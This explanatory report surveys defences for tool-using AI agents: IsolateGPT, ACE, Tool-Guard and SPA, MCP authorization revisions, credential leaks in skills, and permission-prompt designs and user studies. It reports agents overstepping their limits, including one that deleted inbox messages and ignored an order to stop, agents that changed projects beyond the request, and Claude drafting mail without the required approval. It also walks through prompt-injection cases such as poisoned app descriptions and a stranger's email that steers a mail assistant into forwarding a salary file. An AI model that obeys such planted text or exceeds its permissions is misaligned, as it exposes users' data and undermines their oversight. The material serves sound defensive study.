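Li, Mallick and colleagues (*ACE*, 2025) attacked IsolateGPT at the points where a model that could influence the whole task still read text from the apps. They used the same two ride-hailing apps.

The hub's planner was one such point because it chose apps by reading their descriptions. Li and colleagues added an instruction in Quick Ride's description to leave Metro Hail out of the plan. The planner left it out, and the user received Quick Ride's fare without learning that IsolateGPT had dropped Metro Hail.

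The other two attacks used an app's output. In one, Quick Ride returned text that led the model coordinating the task to report an inflated fare for Metro Hail, the result IsolateGPT was supposed to prevent. In the other, an app returned a claim that all fare-calculating apps were compromised and used for illegal activities. IsolateGPT stopped the task without calling the remaining honest app and gave the user a vague error message.

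Wu and colleagues describe IsolateGPT as using a spoke with no app of its own to combine the fares, while Li and colleagues place the model that does this in the hub. In both descriptions, one model reads the replies from both apps. A fare can include an instruction if it arrives as free text, but not if the format allows only a number.

Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the apps' descriptions before listing the apps, and the attack on the planner violates that assumption. The assumption was optimistic, because registries struggle to judge descriptions. Li and colleagues show that these attacks are possible by giving one worked example of each, but they don't report how often the attacks succeed.

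### ACE: planning from the user's request alone

ACE, which stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, makes the plan before any model has read text from an integration. It would handle the email request like this:

1. A model reads only the user's request and invents the apps it would need, each with a name, a description and typed inputs and outputs. It then writes a short program that uses these imaginary apps, in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
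2. ACE looks for installed apps that match the imaginary ones. It first removes those with very different descriptions. A model then compares each remaining app with the imaginary app separately and writes code to translate between their inputs and outputs.
3. ACE checks where the program would send data and rejects any plan that breaks the user's policy.
4. Each app runs in its own container and receives only the data it needs. ACE treats an app's output as data of the declared type and never puts it in a model's context for planning.

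The program for the email request might look like this:

```
report = FileFetcher("annual_report.pdf")
EmailSender(recipient="John Doe", attachment=report)
```

A hidden instruction in an incoming email could not add a step to this program or change the recipient, because the model finishes planning before any app runs. Li and colleagues' attack on the planner also fails, because ACE assesses Metro Hail without showing the model Quick Ride's description, so that description can't remove Metro Hail from the plan. If the user wants to compare fares, the program can call every installed app that matches.

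An app's description still affects whether ACE selects it. A malicious email app with a convincing description could match the imaginary EmailSender and receive the report. If one plan's apps need only some of the privileges that another plan's apps need, ACE prefers the first plan. It chooses at random between plans it can't rank this way, so a malicious app that requests no more access than its honest competitors has a fair chance of being selected.

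### A rule for where data may go

The check in step 3 limits what such an app can receive. The notation s → d means the policy permits data from source s to reach app d. When data comes from several sources, the host may pass it to d only if s → d holds for every source. The labels stay with the data as it moves, so a summary of a private file keeps the file's label.

Suppose the user's policy permits user → drive, user → email and drive → email, and nothing else.

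| Proposed step | Sources of the data | Receiving app | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the annual report | user | drive | Allowed |
| Email the report to John Doe | user, drive | email | Allowed |
| Send the report to a weather app | user, drive | weather | Refused, because the policy has no drive → weather |

ACE applies the rule to levels of sensitivity instead of individual sources. In its notation, c₁ ⊑ c₂ means that data in class c₁ may flow to a place cleared for class c₂. In one of the paper's examples, a plan loads bank details labeled "financial" and passes them to an email app cleared only for "personal" data. ACE rejects the plan before running any of it.

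The check also covers leaks that don't copy the data directly. If a program writes "0" or "1" depending on the first character of a secret, the output reveals something about the secret, so ACE gives the output the secret's label. But the user assigns the labels, so ACE won't detect a leak from a confidential file that the user has labeled public.

The rule also doesn't stop a hijacked model from using the email app to send a different file from the cloud drive to an attacker, because the policy permits data to go from the drive to the email app. In ACE, the fixed plan stops this attack because it contains one fetch and one email, both taken from the user's request. A host that lets the model plan as it goes would need a further rule about who may supply the recipient's address.

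### ACE's results

Li and colleagues ran ACE on the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, and none of them caused it to call an attacker's app. The three attacks on IsolateGPT also failed against ACE. The InjecAgent result follows largely from ACE's design, because the benchmark's attacks arrive in one app's output and are meant to make the model call another app, and ACE has no model that reads outputs and chooses the next app. The benchmark didn't test whether a malicious app with a plausible description could get into the plan.

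In its best configuration, ACE completed 75.2% of the users' tasks, using GPT-4o to write the abstract plan and o3-mini to match the apps. It found the right app for 82.1% of tasks and ran it successfully in 91.7% of those cases. When one model did both jobs, the completion rate ranged from 47.2% for GPT-4o to 67.8% for Qwen 2.5. The paper doesn't report running times or costs.

The planner can misread a request because it doesn't see the installed apps' descriptions. When a user asked, "Find my future flight," the planner made up an app for finding new flights, but the user's Expedia app looked up existing reservations. ACE didn't match the two, so the task failed. A planner with access to the Expedia description might have interpreted the request as being about a flight already booked. In another case, ACE found the right Dropbox app but wrote translation code that looked for the file's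 size in the wrong place, so the task crashed.

### Tool-Guard: separating descriptions after a warning sign

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less strict system, Tool-Guard, designed to defend against tool poisoning that affects other tools. Its planner can read the descriptions of installed tools, but not always together.

Tool-Guard starts with all the tools in one group, and the planner works normally. Before each call, a model checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether details such as account numbers come from the request or an earlier result. These checks don't include the tool descriptions. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard blocks it and moves the tool involved to a second group. It then asks the planner for the next step twice, each time showing it only one group's descriptions. If a poisoned description led to a blocked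 payment call, the payment tool remains available, but the planner no longer sees that description when it considers a payment.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Without a defence, poisoned descriptions succeeded 10.3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. With Tool-Guard, the average over five runs was 0.8% on that model and 1.5% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini completed 66% of the tasks without an attack and 57% under attack, while GPT-4o fell from 69% to 55%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell much further, from 62% to 38%, so an attacker could still disrupt the user's work without achieving the original aim.

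In a further test on GPT-4o, the researchers removed the separate groups and kept only the checks. Attacks succeeded at the same rate, 2.1%, but the model completed 56% of tasks instead of 72%. The checks therefore provided most of the protection against attacks, while the separation helped the model find another way to finish the task.

This makes Tool-Guard's protection depend on a model's judgement. Poisoned descriptions can't reach the checks directly, but the check on account numbers and similar details reads earlier tool results, which an attacker may also control. When an automated method was used to improve the poisoned descriptions, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 2.1% of the time, up from none. Tool-Guard used about 45% more text than an undefended agent and took 3.7 times as long.

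### SPA: checking whether data is trustworthy

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) also has the model write the whole plan before any tool runs. It labels each piece of data by how private and how trustworthy it is. The trust label deals with attacks that need no instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice on which an attacker has changed the account number. An agent that follows the user's plan exactly would still pay the attacker. SPA can block the payment because the account number comes from an untrusted document and the payment tool requires trusted data.

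SPA also keeps these labels across conversations. If the agent stores the invoice on Monday and the user asks for the payment on Tuesday, SPA still treats the invoice's account number as untrusted. The planner sees a note describing what the stored item is, but not its contents.

Girrens and Wang tested four versions on AgentDojo, using GPT-5.4-nano. Each version faced 949 attacks through the results that tools returned.

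| Planner reads the installed tools' descriptions | Data-flow checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Yes | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| No | Off | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| No | On | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Fixing the plan in advance left only four successful attacks even with the checks off. Turning the checks on stopped those four but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half, which looks like a poor trade on AgentDojo. That benchmark mostly tests injected instructions, and one with more altered account numbers would probably show a larger benefit from the checks.

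The results in the first two rows are also weak evidence about tool poisoning, because the planner in those versions read the tools' descriptions and the attacks didn't use those descriptions. To protect against poisoned descriptions, SPA can plan with imaginary tools, as ACE does, but about three-quarters of those runs failed because SPA couldn't match the imaginary tools to real ones. ACE found a match for 82.1% of its tasks. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or the matching method, and the two papers measure completion differently, so it's still unclear how well this kind of planning can work.

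### When one result determines the next step

The main objection to strict separation is that useful tasks often depend on what an integration returns. If a user asks the agent to "read John's email and do what he asks", the agent has to treat part of the email as an instruction. A plan written before the agent reads the email can't include the right steps, and a rule against following instructions in emails would forbid the task.

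Most tasks in AgentDojo are less open than that. Girrens and Wang found that all 97 include a later step that depends on an earlier result, but only nine include an action that should happen only if a condition is met. A fixed plan can handle many such tasks by leaving a blank for the result, as the email program does with the report. It can also include choices that the planner foresees, such as booking a flight only if it costs less than $300.

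SPA's rules make it harder to fill in missing details. If an untrusted website supplies a flight's price, SPA also treats the decision to book as untrusted and may refuse it. In the version of SPA that read tool descriptions, the checks stopped about 53% of runs, usually because an untrusted result would have gone into a tool that required trusted data. A person doing the same task would often use that result without hesitation.

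More specific rules could recover some of these tasks. Girrens and Wang suggest setting different requirements for different inputs to the same tool. An email's recipient might have to come from the user or a trusted address book, while the body could include text from a website. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check that compares each input with what the user wanted. In a replay of 20 attacks and 20 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo, it blocked every attack but also rejected five harmless tasks. A simpler defence, a list of permitted domains, did about as well against the attacks and rejected no harmless tasks, because the list happened to suit the few legitimate domains in the test. Both results come from fixed tool calls, not a working agent.

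Labels can also cause restrictions to build up during a long task, a problem that *APPA* (2026) addresses. Once an agent has read one untrusted page, everything it does afterwards may count as untrusted. When APPA blocks a call, it offers the agent a way to continue, such as permission for that call alone. It can also have the agent examine untrusted data in a separate subtask, which keeps the data out of the main context.

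IsolateGPT avoids much of this loss by passing difficult decisions to the user. This kept its task scores level with the version without isolation, but the tests granted every permission automatically. In ordinary use, its security and usefulness would both depend on the user answering permission requests correctly.

A host can apply stricter separation to some actions than to others. It could let the model adapt its plan while searching public websites, but require a fixed plan or a trusted source before the model sends money or shares private files. The flow rules would still have to cover searches, because a search URL can carry private data out.

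These results come from research systems tested mostly on prepared tasks. Wu and colleagues have released IsolateGPT's code and worked with LlamaIndex, which makes a framework for building AI applications, to offer it as an add-on package. Developers can try the design, but that isn't evidence that any commercial platform has adopted it.

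## Access tokens and permission scopes

Much of the data people want an assistant to use is in accounts on other companies' servers, such as mailboxes, calendars and shared drives. Each company decides what outside software may do there, and usually controls this by issuing access tokens. An access token is a string of characters that the software sends with each request to show that the user has granted it access.

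### Signing in without handing over a password

Websites once asked users for their email password to import their contacts. A site with the password could do anything the user could, and the user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that relied on it. An API key, a long secret that a developer creates for a program, is easier to cancel, but it often gives broad access and never expires.

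OAuth is a standard that avoids sharing the password. Suppose a user connects an assistant to a mail service.

1. The assistant opens the mail service's own login page in the user's browser.
2. The user signs in there, so the assistant never sees the password.
3. The mail service lists the permissions that the assistant wants, called scopes, such as "read mail", and the user agrees.
4. The mail service returns a short-lived code through the browser, and the assistant exchanges it for an access token that carries those scopes.
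5. The assistant presents the token with each request. The mail service checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its scopes cover the request.

The user can later cancel this one token without affecting anything else. A thief who copies it gets only the access its scopes allow, and only until it expires. But most access tokens work for anyone who holds them, so hosts and integrations have to keep them secret.

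Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists the parties that an MCP connection can involve: a user, a host, one or more MCP servers, the authorization servers that issue tokens, and the outside services that the MCP servers call. The host presents one token to the MCP server. If the MCP server then calls a separate mail service, it needs another token.

### Five revisions of MCP authorization

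MCP had no authorization rules when it launched, so each developer had to choose a login method (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The table summarises the official changelogs since then.

| Revision | Main additions | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Developers had no common login method |
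| June 2025 | A standard way to find a server's authorization server, and tokens requested for one named MCP server | A malicious server could obtain tokens meant for another |
| November 2025 | Requests for further scopes during use, and client IDs in the form of web addresses | Hosts asked for broad access at the first login, and often had no prior arrangement with the authorization server |
| July 2026 | A check on which authorization server has replied, and credentials tied to the authorization server that issued them | A malicious authorization server could trick a client into sending it another server's codes |

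The client is the part of the host that communicates with an MCP server. An authorization server uses the client ID to identify the program asking for access. Under the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, a program registers itself automatically and receives an ID. The newer method uses a web address as the ID, and the program's developer publishes a description of the program there. This proves that the developer controls the domain, but not which program on the user's computer is waiting for the authorization code, so Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that malware on that computer could pose as a well-known host.

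The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol deprecated the older method, which is planned for removal in a future version. The protocol's policy leaves at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so hosts and servers can keep using the older method in the meantime.

Older servers don't have to follow any of this. Authorization is still optional in the current specification, according to Model Context Protocol. Local servers that use standard input and output are supposed to take their credentials from the computer's environment. Such a server often holds an ordinary API key with whatever access its owner gave it, and the checks in the table never apply.

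Dhamsania suggests that servers from MCP's first year probably rely on outdated assumptions, but the article infers this from dates and has no survey of servers. Adoption of the latest revision started slowly. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out. Three days later, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* listed that version of the developer kit as the only client in its comparison that checked the authorization server's identity. Zuplo sells API management software, and three days is a short time for judging adoption. A release note reproduced on *MCP*, a page that tracks software releases, says the earlier revision may stay in use for an "undetermined amount of time".

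The rules will probably change again. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organisations among the priorities for coming releases.

### Tying a token to one server

Suppose a company runs a mail server and lets employees connect a weather server from an outside developer, and both servers accept tokens from the company's login system. If a token worked on any server, the developer could take a token sent to the weather server and use it on the mail server. The stated reason for the June 2025 change to the Model Context Protocol was to prevent this kind of theft.

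The client now has to name the MCP server it will use, both when it sends the user to log in and when it collects the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires every MCP server to reject tokens issued for a different one. A mail server would therefore reject a token issued for a weather server. This works only if the authorization server records the intended destination in the token and the mail server checks it.

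An MCP server also isn't allowed to forward the host's token to an outside service. Forwarding it would let requests bypass checks that the MCP server was meant to make, and the outside service could log requests under the wrong program, which would complicate any investigation.

Restricting a token to one server does not stop a thief who copies the mail token from using it on the mail server.

### Requesting further scopes when a task needs them

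Since November 2025, according to *Model Context Protocol*, the protocol has let a client start with a few scopes and add more later. If a client instead requested every scope at the first login, anyone who stole a token could use all of them. A file assistant might begin with only read permission. When the user first asks it to save a change, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client sends the user back to the authorization server to approve that scope, then retries the call with a new token.

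The scopes a client first requests depend on the server's developer. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Advertising the full list, which the security guidance calls a common mistake, then leads to the broad tokens this design was meant to avoid. Each time the client adds a scope, it also requests its earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. Over a long period of use, the token tends to accumulate permissions that the current task doesn't need.

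WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that this procedure covers only what a token may do. The specification has no rule for checking how recently the user proved they were present. A login from hours earlier may therefore be enough to obtain a token with broader permissions, even if the user has since left the desk.

### The missing issuer check in the Python kit

A host may use dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the user logs in at a legitimate authorization server, but the client treats the response as coming from the attacker's server. The client then sends the legitimate server's authorization code to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token.

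An existing OAuth defence against stolen codes requires the client to supply a secret it created at the start of the login. This defence fails here because the client sends the secret to the attacker along with the code.

The July 2026 revision addresses this by having the client record which authorization server it chose. An honest server includes its own name, the issuer, in its reply. If the two names differ, the client stops before sending the code anywhere. The client must compare the names when the reply includes one, but authorization servers are still only advised to include it. Model Context Protocol (2026) says the check adds little overhead and that mix-up attacks are more of a concern than usual in MCP because one client connects to many servers.

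The maintainers had known about the gap for some time. A security researcher who publishes as felixbillieres reported the attack to Anthropic. By the researcher's account, Anthropic agreed that the attack would work and closed the report as a duplicate. A public request to make the issuer check mandatory was already open, and there was no patch when the researcher wrote that account.

Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* found that, as of 31 July 2026, this release of the official Python SDK still did not check the issuer. The release implements the November 2025 revision of the MCP specification, which did not require the check, so a developer could follow that revision and still build a client that sent credentials to the wrong party. Version 2.0.0 added the check.

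The same kit had a separate server-side flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) explains that affected servers matched requests to sessions by session ID alone. Anyone who learned or guessed an ID could send messages in another user's session, whichever token they presented. The newest revision has no protocol-level sessions, but servers can still issue identifiers for shopping baskets and the like. A developer who treats such an identifier as proof of identity would repeat the mistake.

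### Credentials that skills leak

A skill's script needs no faulty login to get hold of credentials, because on many hosts it can already read the user's stored keys.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often skills expose such secrets. Many of them also worked on the study that confirmed 157 malicious skills. The team drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a February 2026 snapshot of 170,226 on the SkillsMP marketplace.

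| Stage | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Files suggested unsafe handling of a credential | 3,156 |
| Showed suspicious behaviour when run | 1,427 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 520 |

In the third stage, the researchers ran each skill through Claude Code in a container with fake credentials. They ran it three times with an ordinary request and three times with hostile text planted in the material it would process. Three reviewers then compared the skill's behaviour with its documentation. Most of the 907 skills the reviewers cleared had only sent a credential to the service that needed it.

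Of the 520 confirmed skills (3.1% of the sample), 437 were carelessly written and 83 were malicious. Together they contained 1,708 separate problems. The carelessly written skills accounted for 1,371 of the problems, including 1,007 caused by code that printed or logged sensitive values. Programmers routinely print such values while testing. In an ordinary program the text stays on the developer's screen, but a host places a script's output in the model's context. One Google Workspace skill printed both its access token and its refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens after the first expires.

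An attacker still needs a way to get a printed token out of the context, such as a prompt injection. The paper nevertheless describes 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal execution. By its own breakdown, 237 of the 520 behaved normally until the researchers planted hostile text, so at most 283 leaked consistently in ordinary use.

Of the 520 skills, 107 had credentials written into their files, where anyone who downloads the skill can read them. The credentials usually belong to the developer, who is therefore the first to be harmed. In 72% of these cases, the project's history mentioned AI coding tools. The paper attributes the problem to those tools, but it doesn't report what share of the skills without exposed credentials also mentioned them, and that share may be just as high.

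A developer who exposes a key has to cancel it at the service that issued it, because deleting it from the project doesn't remove it from copies of the project. After the researchers reported the problem and developers cleaned up their projects, the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies.

The 83 malicious skills are about one in 205, roughly three times the rate in the earlier count. The studies used different filters, so the difference isn't evidence that the rate tripled. One of the 83 was called "badguy1", which suggests that at least some may have been demonstrations.

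### The confused deputy

An attacker can sometimes misuse a credential without stealing it, by getting a program that already has the credential to use it on the attacker's behalf. Norman Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a folder that also held billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

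One version of this affects MCP servers that connect many hosts to an outside service under a single client ID. Once a user has approved that ID, the outside service may skip its consent page on later requests. An attacker can register their own client with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user opens the link and the service skips the consent page, the MCP server sends an access code to the attacker's address.

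GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) records an account takeover of this kind in FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers. To prevent this, an MCP server has to prompt the user separately for each new client and show the client's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the authorization code.

### A mail assistant that forwards a private file

No such fix exists when the model is the deputy. Suppose a user gives an assistant two scopes, one for reading mail and one for sending it, and asks it to answer any routine unread messages. One message, from a stranger, contains text that induces the model to look for a salary file that a colleague sent last month and forward it to the stranger.

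| Call | Scope needed | Scope check | Whose purpose it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the unread messages | Read | Passes | The user's |
| Open the stranger's message | Read | Passes | The user's |
| Find the salary file | Read | Passes | The stranger's |
| Send the file to the stranger | Send | Passes | The stranger's |

The mail server applies roughly this rule to each call:

```
allow = token is for this server
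        AND token is current
        AND scopes cover this operation on this resource
```

The rule doesn't account for why a call was made or where the recipient's address came from. If the user had asked the assistant to send the salary file to an accountant, the last two calls would have looked the same apart from the address. The mail server receives only the finished request, so it can't detect that the address came from a stranger's message. The host could detect this if it tracked the origin of each piece of data, but a scope doesn't carry that information.

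Everything in this example works as designed. The token is genuine, the mail server is not malicious, and the user agreed to let the assistant read and send mail.

### What finer controls stop

Narrower permissions would still block some versions of the attack.

| Control | What it stops | Harmful calls that remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grants for reading and sending | Sending anything during a task that needs only reading | Reading the salary file, then passing its contents to another integration |
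| Short-lived tokens | Using a stolen token days later | Every call made while the token is current |
| Access to certain folders only | Finding a file kept elsewhere | Forwarding anything in the permitted folders |
| A limit on recipients | Sending the file to a stranger | Sending it to a colleague who shouldn't see it |

Granting read and write access separately probably brings the most benefit for the effort, because many tasks never need to change anything. Dhamsania cites Microsoft's advice against "full mailbox access where read-only would do". An assistant that only summarises mail needs only read access, so it could not have sent the file with the mail tool. It could still have leaked the contents through another tool, for example by putting them in the address of a web page it was asked to fetch. The user in the example also wanted replies, so that task needed both scopes.

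Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft, so they help against the leaks in skills. According to Dhamsania, Microsoft issues them even for traffic inside its own network. Dhamsania also advises fetching credentials for each call, because a token that a server has kept in memory since startup is hard to revoke. Neither measure affects the mail attack, because its four calls might take half a minute and a one-hour token would still be valid. A host with a refresh token can also get another token when the hour is up.

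Limits on a call's arguments restrict harmful actions most directly, but most scopes are too coarse to set them. A "send mail" scope covers one recipient or fifty, and a short reply or a 40-page attachment. The mail server's developers have to write the finer rules. A rule that permits only addresses inside the company would stop an outside attacker, but it would also stop the user from answering customers, and an attacker with a compromised company account would get past it.

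As a compromise, MCP lets a server decide which scopes a call needs after looking at its arguments. A mail server could let the assistant reply to colleagues freely but require a further scope to send an attachment to an outside address. A stranger's request for such an attachment would then fail until somebody approved it. The added scope would have to cover only that message, because if the token kept it, the next stranger's request would pass without approval.

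## Asking the user for permission

On most AI platforms, if a mail server requires extra approval before sending an unusual attachment, the user has to give it. They may see an unfamiliar command and two buttons in the middle of other work. Hosts ask for approval in several ways, and some decide on the user's behalf.

### Five forms of consent

| Form | What the user sees | What enforces the answer |
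|---|---|---|
| Approval at installation | A list of the access that the integration wants, before it has done anything | A sandbox for local code, or the service that checks the access token |
| Approval for each action | A description of one call, with buttons to allow or deny it | The host, which holds the call until the user answers |
| Standing "always allow" | One more button on the same prompt, then no further prompts | A rule that the host saves and compares with later calls |
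| Rules written in advance | A settings page or a text box | A program that matches calls to the rules, or a model that interprets them |
| Automated decision | Often nothing, or a prompt in doubtful cases | The host, which acts on a prediction or a model's verdict |

Phones ask users for permission both when they install an app and while they use it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither approach suits agents well. Approval at installation works when a developer can list an app's needs beforehand, but an agent works out what data it needs during the task. Approval during use works on a phone because an app asks for only a few things, such as the user's location. An agent may need many separate pieces of personal data for one request, and asking about each would remove much of the benefit of using it.

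An instruction in the chat to ask before acting doesn't belong in the table, because nothing enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. An instruction can also drop out of the context when the host shortens a long session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found such lost instructions in 28 of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. A model that follows instructions more reliably would not have helped in those cases, because the instruction was no longer in its context.

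Hosts can also fail to fully enforce the user's answer. In 77 of the reports, the host's rules covered its built-in file tools but not the commands an agent ran, so an agent that could not open a file with the built-in tool could still print it with a command.

### One approval and two files

In a test that Infosecurity Magazine describes, Ox Security connected a malicious MCP server to Claude Code, which was running the older model Haiku 3.5. The server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and got them without another permission prompt.

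According to Ox's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user has chosen "always allow", and that the model's detection of malicious content is best-effort and not a security boundary. A newer model might have refused the second request, but the saved permission would still have allowed it.

Ox and Anthropic disagree about what the user approved. An approval can cover a tool, a resource, the exact arguments of a call, or a purpose, and the choice among these would have changed how the request for `.env` was handled.

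| Approval covers | Example | Later request for `.env` | What the host must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | This tool may run | Goes through | The tool's name |
| A resource | This tool may read the "notes" folder | Prompts again, if the file is elsewhere | The file's real location |
| An argument | This tool may read meeting.txt | Prompts again | The exact details of the call |
| A purpose | This tool may read whatever it needs to summarise the meeting | Should fail | Why the agent wants the file |

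Anthropic's answer is consistent with an approval that covers a tool, but the user gave that approval when asked for access to one harmless file and could reasonably have thought it covered only that file. A button labelled "always allow this server to read any file" would have made the choice much clearer with almost no extra effort. Even a narrower approval would not have stopped a malicious server running locally without a sandbox.

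Zhong and colleagues reproduce another example, a prompt that OpenAI's Codex showed when a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained a dense script and an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files. A user who chose that option would have approved the command for other files too.

Approvals for exact arguments are the safest of the first three, but they produce the most prompts because almost every call is new. Approvals for a folder or a web address are a reasonable compromise, and a sandbox can enforce them. None of the three limits the purpose for which an agent uses its access. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects as well, without exceeding its permissions.

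Refusals are ambiguous too. Another developer denied several of Codex's requests while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different method, and the developer couldn't tell whether that method complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. For example, a user could refuse to let the agent open a password file, or could forbid anything that needs the password, which would also stop the agent from looking for it elsewhere.

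Saved approvals can also leak information. Claude Code keeps its "don't ask again" choices in a settings file, which developers sometimes publish along with their code. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro, a security company, found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories. Apiiro found another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings files and saved conversations. The secrets probably got there because some approved commands contained passwords or keys, which Claude Code saved along with the approval.

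### Twenty-one proposals and five products

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let individual users control an agent's permissions. They collected the proposals between April and early June 2026, and 12 were papers that had not been peer reviewed. Roesner worked on IsolateGPT and the permission study by Wu and colleagues, both of which the review covers.

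The review compares how users state their preferences, how each system turns these into rules, and how it enforces the rules. In some systems the user picks from fixed options, such as "always", "once" and "never". In others the user writes ordinary sentences, fills in structured rules or writes code. Some systems predict the rules from the user's request, so the user doesn't have to specify any.

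Three aims recurred across the proposals. Twelve tried to reduce the user's work. Eleven expressed their rules in a formal notation with an exact meaning. Twelve used deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code or the user, rather than a language model, decides whether a call may go ahead.

Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieved all three aims. The aims conflict because ordinary language is easiest for users, but someone or something has to translate it into exact rules. The PRUDENTIA system has formal rules and deterministic enforcement but relies on frequent prompts. AC4A lets users write ordinary sentences, but it never fully defines its formal notation, and outside tool providers supply its enforcement code, which may use AI.

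The review's own lists cast doubt on this conclusion, because they place a system called FORGE under all three aims. According to the lists, users write FORGE's rules in ordinary language, and the system expresses them formally and enforces them deterministically. The main text doesn't explain why FORGE falls short. Michael and Roesner think a system that meets all three aims is technically achievable.

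Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. None of the 21 includes a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

Michael and Roesner then tried five commercial products in late May and early June 2026.

| Product | How it asked | What the user could not control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes went ahead without asking |
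| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Prompts for access to folders | The user couldn't withdraw access within a session, and reopened sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that needed permission | The user couldn't approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It could open Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required |
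| Codex | Prompts, with optional review by a model | Automated review applied to every tool in a session or to none |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most troubling because its setting was misleading. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the call carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The tag is much better evidence than a model's account of its own behaviour, which is weak. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who selects "Needs approval" expects to be asked. Users could avoid the hidden review only by always allowing the tool or by blocking it.

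By contrast, Codex had a visible setting for automated review, which was off by default. These products change quickly and their code is private, so the details may already be out of date. During the test, though, most users had to choose between answering many prompts and accepting automated decisions they couldn't easily inspect.

### How developers handle requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

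| Reported behaviour | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims requests | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

These answers probably overstate how careful people are, because few like to admit that they click without reading. In the interviews, one developer had stopped caring after a run of similar requests, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

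Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are tired or careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve exactly that share. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how often users approve requests they should refuse, and whether that rate rises with the number of prompts.

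Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. This makes sense for preventing damage to files, but it underrates the risk that the agent will leak what it reads through another integration. However, about 62% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 59% would never grant access to email or other personal information.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, that show what can happen when review fails. The reports include 158 incidents of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. The researchers classified 100 of them by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its work.

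Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, so no prompt could have helped. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, and six reports had both problems. For example, approving a command such as `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever the script contains, but the prompt shows only the script's name.

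In these reports, the user is rarely the only cause of a review failure. Weaknesses in the host contributed to the failures in 218 reports and mistakes by the model to those in 168, with many reports counted under more than one heading. The reports can't be used to estimate how often approvals go wrong, because people post about deleted files and not about the prompts that prevented a deletion.

### Prompts, automated review and written rules compared

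Yan tested three forms of consent on 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and errands. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying travel insurance, reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was away.

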